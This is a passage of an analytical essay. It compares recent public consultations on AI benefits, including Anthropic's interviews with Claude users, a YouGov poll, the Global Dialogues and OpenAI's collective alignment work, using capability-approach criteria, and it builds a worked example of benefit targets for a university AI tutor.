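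A designer can't work out the woman's goals from the formula, so someone has to ask her. London and Heidari regard methods for consulting people as a complement to their model. They also distinguish her considered values from her other preferences, such as a strong momentary desire. A survey answer could express either.

Their model treats a person's values as fixed and covers only the time when she uses the system. This is a serious limitation for products people use every day for years, because they may change what their users want.

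### Nussbaum's list in AI ethics

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also builds on Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. It interprets her as allowing additions to the list but no removals, since removing an item would violate human dignity. On this interpretation, a survey of users could reveal a benefit missing from the list but could not show that an item should be removed. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also relies on Nussbaum's version of the capability approach.

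The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) surveyed the public in 21 countries and 36 languages for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, which it says represents 63 per cent of the world's population. The survey was one of the sources for that year's *Human Development Report*, which emphasizes people's choices in shaping AI. UNDP chose countries at different levels of the Human Development Index. This range matters because a benefit such as access to a doctor may be urgent in one country and routine in another.

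### Eighty thousand interviews with Claude users

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports what 80,508 people in 159 countries said during one week. A version of Claude conducted the interviews in 70 languages, asking set questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. The main question about benefits was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

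Claude then sorted the answers, giving each person one main wish.

| Main wish | Share (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8 | Handing over routine tasks to do better work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7 | Growth, emotional support, health |
| Life management | 13.5 | Help with schedules and mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1 | More time for family, hobbies and rest |
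| Financial independence | 9.7 | Income and economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4 | Progress on disease, poverty, climate |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7 | Starting and expanding a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4 | Knowledge and skills |
| Creative expression | 5.6 | Making games, music, films, books |

The follow-up questions changed many of the results. People often began by talking about productivity but gave other reasons when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. For example, a wish to automate email turned out to be a wish for more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother on a Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Clark's "why" questions had a similar effect in South Africa, where people who asked for a house explained that they wanted privacy and peace of mind.

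The interviewer also asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. The most common concerns were unreliable answers (27 per cent), jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and human autonomy (22 per cent). Another 16 per cent worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. A student in Japan felt that Claude was drawing the line for them, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion."

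Anthropic doesn't compare these answers with Nussbaum's list, but they are closer to practical reason than anything in the six local lists, which had no clear match for it. People may assume they can reach their own conclusions, and mention this ability only when something seems to threaten it. If so, asking people only about their hopes will miss some of what they value most.

### A list of seventeen hopes

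At about the same time, Anthropic commissioned a survey that included people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17.

Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's came first, with 48 per cent. Helping people with disabilities got 36 per cent, while technological progress and making life easier each got 23 per cent. Therapy and reducing loneliness ranked lowest.

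These priorities look very different from those of the Claude users, of whom only 9.4 per cent had a main wish that concerned society as a whole. But the two groups were also asked in different ways. The Claude users were asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, and they could say anything, though only one wish was recorded. The other group were asked about their hopes for AI in general and chose three from a list. The list itself may have affected their answers, since children in Florence answered very differently before and after they heard one.

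So the contrast doesn't show that users are more self-interested than other people. Anthropic could have learned more by asking a random half of the Americans the magic wand question before they saw the list. It could also have compared the hopes of frequent and infrequent users in the American survey. Its published summary does this for fears and views on regulation, but not for hopes.

Unlike the interviews, the survey can record reluctance. For most of the 14 workplace tasks it listed, a majority of Americans did not want AI involved in their own jobs. Even for research and data analysis, which they thought AI did best, nearly half did not want AI involved.

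### Jobs, health care and schools

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works to give the public more influence over AI, runs regular international surveys called Global Dialogues. The eighth, in February 2026, was about sharing the wealth that AI creates. According to the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries took part. When asked what would make AI beneficial for their communities, they most often named creating and protecting jobs, making health care accessible, and improving education, at 21 per cent each.

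Asking about a community produced yet another set of priorities. They look more like the answers Clark heard in Wallacedene than those of the Claude users, though many of the participants also use AI daily.

Participants write answers in their own words and vote on answers that others have written. According to Remesh, whose platform the organizers use, each person votes on only a few answers, and a statistical model estimates how many people would agree with each of the rest. For example, an estimated 59 per cent agreed with one participant's answer that meaningful work gives people purpose, stability and social connection. This method is useful because it measures support for a point separately from how many people raise it, so a participant can raise a point that nobody else thought of and find that most people agree.

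Two other results show how much an answer can depend on what the question leaves unstated. If AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent would want free public services for their community, and 10 per cent would want cash. But when the organizers asked how a global AI fund should deliver resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people, and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust governments to provide them, since 56 per cent distrusted their own. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that anyone who asks about a benefit should also ask who ought to provide it.

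The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and 67 per cent were under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project scores how closely each round's participants match the world's population, with 1 as a perfect match. The eighth round scored almost 1 for gender, but 0.58 for country and 0.64 for the balance between urban and rural people. Those scores cover 904 participants, 137 fewer than in the main account.

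### Ranking a chatbot's answers

OpenAI asked people how its models should behave, a narrower question than what benefits AI should bring, but the exercise is still useful here because it led to a change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices.

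OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, by having an AI model apply the Spec to the same answers. The participants, who didn't read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

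The 80 per cent agreement is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model read the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec, much as a researcher who knows Nussbaum's list may find it in villagers' answers.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, partly with a model and partly through a researcher who read the comments. After internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

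Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer. But OpenAI did not show these to anyone else, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. The Florence survey had the same weakness. A new idea could not win support because nobody else heard it.

Earlier projects have given the public some influence over AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that in June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about making AI safe, and that OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further by turning public statements into written principles and training a language model to follow them.

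### How the exercises compare with fieldwork

The table judges the four recent exercises by six lessons from the studies of capabilities. The organizers did not set themselves these tests.

| Test | Claude users | US public | Global Dialogues, round 8 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions before closed ones | Yes | No | For some subjects | No |
| Includes non-users | No | Yes, if they are online | Few, since 98% encounter AI every week | Participants varied in how much they used AI |
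| Keeps unexpected answers visible | In quotations, but not in the nine categories | Reports no write-in answers | Yes, others can vote on them | Only in the published data |
| Separates naming from ranking | No, Claude chose each person's main wish | No, people only chose from a list | Yes, people write and then vote | No, people mainly ranked |
| Returns results to respondents | Published, and possibly emailed | Published | Published with the data | Published, but without checking the proposals |
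| Lets respondents change the outcome | No commitment | No commitment | No decision attached | Some changes, after internal review |

The Claude interviews used the most open question but gave people no power over what followed. OpenAI's participants had the most influence, but only over answers to prompts the company had chosen.

All four did badly at giving participants results they could challenge. Anthropic says it may send participants one email with the published findings. That is better than telling them nothing, but it gives them less say than the Yawuru focus groups, who could reject an indicator, or Alkire's groups, who could comment on her report before Oxfam saw it.

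A company could fix this fairly cheaply. It could send a few thousand participants its summary of their interviews, ask whether it states their main wish correctly, and publish how often they say no. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* partly addresses the lack of influence by letting organizations sign up as a "committed audience", promising to take the results into account. That is still consultation on Crocker's scale, but respondents would at least know who had promised to listen.

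Including people who don't use AI is harder, because most of these exercises recruit online. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions about generative AI with laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. It opens with a remark that there is "a canyon" between what companies expect people to do with AI and what people want to do with it. An exercise that includes only a company's own customers is unlikely to measure that gap well.

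### Robeyns' criteria and the nine wishes

The nine categories from the Claude interviews are a list of things people value, so Robeyns' criteria for such lists apply, although Anthropic doesn't claim to have followed them.

Anthropic clearly meets the criterion of explicit formulation. It names and describes all nine categories and gives the share of people in each.

It also explains its method, but its justification for one important choice is weak. Claude could assign several concerns to each person but only one wish. Anthropic says this is because people tended to mention several distinct worries, but they also mentioned several benefits. Elsewhere in the interviews, 50 per cent talked about saving time, 33 per cent about learning, 28 per cent about economic empowerment, 22 per cent about better decisions and 16 per cent about emotional support. These figures add up to 149 per cent, so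 the average person mentioned about one and a half of these five benefits alone.

The rule makes a large difference for learning, which was the main wish of 8.4 per cent but came up as a benefit in a third of the interviews. The two figures measure different things, since someone can mention a benefit without wishing for it. But a reader who saw only the 8.4 per cent figure would conclude that few users care about learning.

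The categories suit product design. "Life management", for example, gives a software team something to work on. A health ministry would learn much less, because the list puts support with physical health under personal transformation and cures for diseases under societal transformation.

Robeyns' criterion on levels of generality requires an ideal list before a practical one. Anthropic had only a practical list, because it asked people what AI would do, not what they want from life. It has no ideal list for identifying things people value that AI might leave unchanged or make worse.

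The nine categories do worst on exhaustion and non-reduction. People often start a business to become financially independent, and manage their lives better to have more free time, so the categories in each pair overlap. The list also has no heading for privacy or for having a say in how others use AI, though 13 per cent of respondents were worried about surveillance and privacy, and 15 per cent about governance. The list would have been more complete if it had included what people feared losing as well as what they wished for.

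### From answers to benefit targets

A benefit target is a stated good that an AI system is meant to bring about and that people can use to judge the system. Anthropic's categories are too broad to serve as targets, because the maker of almost any popular product could claim that it promotes "learning and growth".

Suppose a university is considering an AI tutor for all its students. The university and its results are invented, but the three answers in the table come from the Claude interviews.

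| What someone said | Capability | Benefit target |
|---|---|---|
| A student in India can ask AI anything at 2am, while the professor has 60 students and little time for questions | Being able to get an explanation when stuck | Any student can get an explanation she understands before the next class |
| A lawyer in India had feared maths since school but is now learning trigonometry | Being able to return to a subject one had given up | More students who once failed a subject can pass it |
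| Someone in South Korea got excellent grades by memorizing AI's answers and felt self-reproach | Being able to think for oneself | Students with the tutor do at least as well in exams without AI as students who never had it |

The third answer is a regret, but it yields perhaps the most useful target. Without that target, the university might judge the tutor by how many hours students spend with it. Hours are a poor measure of the tutor's success, because a student who copies every answer will use it a lot, and a student who could use it but prefers the library is no worse off.

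The university then interviews 30 of its own students, including 10 who avoid AI. The interviewer asks an open question first, and 2 of the 30 say they value studying with their classmates. The interviewer uses Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities only after this, to check for anything the discussion has missed, much as Alkire's facilitators used their headings.

When she asks about affiliation, 18 students say they would be sorry if everyone worked alone with a tutor and the study groups stopped. The university adds a fourth target, that students who want to study together can still do so, and notes that it came mostly from prompting. When she asks about other species, nobody has anything to say, so the university adds no target. Leaving contact with nature off a list of targets for a tutor doesn't deny that people are entitled to it.

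The students still have to set priorities, because the targets conflict. A tutor that gives the answer at once serves the first target and probably harms the third. Each student ranks the four targets and says which she would give up. The university shows the ranking to the whole group, including the 10 who avoid AI, and lets them correct it. Before the trial begins, the university also announces which results would end it, such as lower marks in exams taken without AI.

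### What users want and what is good for them

One objection to asking users is that they describe what a product already does for them. In the Claude interviews, 81 per cent said that AI had already taken a step towards their vision. AI may be meeting their needs, or they may be wishing for more of what they have seen. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who had found enough value to continue, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. The interviewer was also a version of Claude, which may have made some people more polite.

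The effect isn't complete, however, because people can evidently imagine benefits that a chatbot doesn't provide, especially if the question mentions a magic wand. A participant in Germany wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, leaving time to paint and write poetry, and complained that the reverse was happening. Nearly a fifth said that AI had not delivered what they had imagined.

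User surveys also miss people affected by AI they did not choose to use. London and Heidari give the examples of an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home and a job applicant whose application a program rejects before anyone reads it. Neither is a user, and the applicant may not know that the program exists. If surveyed, the children and the employer might each report a clear benefit.

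A more basic objection is that what people want may not be good for them. Emotional support is a difficult case. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers seven rounds of Global Dialogues in 2025, reports that 67 per cent of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month. Yet Americans put therapy and reducing loneliness at the bottom of their hopes for AI. The samples are very different, but people may well use something regularly without thinking society should aim for more of it.

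Some users change their minds about whether an AI helped them. One South Korean participant in the Claude interviews had a strained friendship and talked to Claude instead of the friend, because Claude seemed to understand. The friendship ended, and the participant now calls turning to Claude "a stupid choice". A few months earlier, the participant would probably have told an interviewer they were satisfied. In London and Heidari's terms, the participant had acted on a preference that conflicted with a considered value. Adaptive preferences raise a related problem, since a lonely person may come to expect no better company than a chatbot.

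This is a good reason to interview the same people more than once, and to also interview people who have stopped using a product. Anthropic announced a further study of whether Claude improves people's lives over time in the ways they want, which would come closer to measuring benefit than a single interview about their wishes.

Surveys can also serve the organization that runs them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) challenges research that collects opinions in one direction, without context, merely to justify further technology. Companies have an interest in finding that people want their products, and in the American survey only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Anthropic wrote the questions for the Claude interviews, and its model sorted the answers and chose representative quotations. The company also published many unwelcome answers, so we need not assume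 bad faith. Outside researchers could still sort a sample of the transcripts independently, as they already can with the data that OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project have released.

Even if users' wishes are unreliable, London and Heidari would let a company decide what is good for users only in rare cases. They describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off it. The friend is justified because she knows where he wants to go, he hasn't noticed that he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and pulling his arm does little harm.

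An AI company can rarely meet the third condition, because it usually has time to tell people what it knows. If it finds that students who rely on its tutor do worse in exams, it can publish the finding and ask students again what they want. Some will still choose quick answers, perhaps because they only need to pass one course. Others will want a tutor that makes them try first, and the company can offer both.
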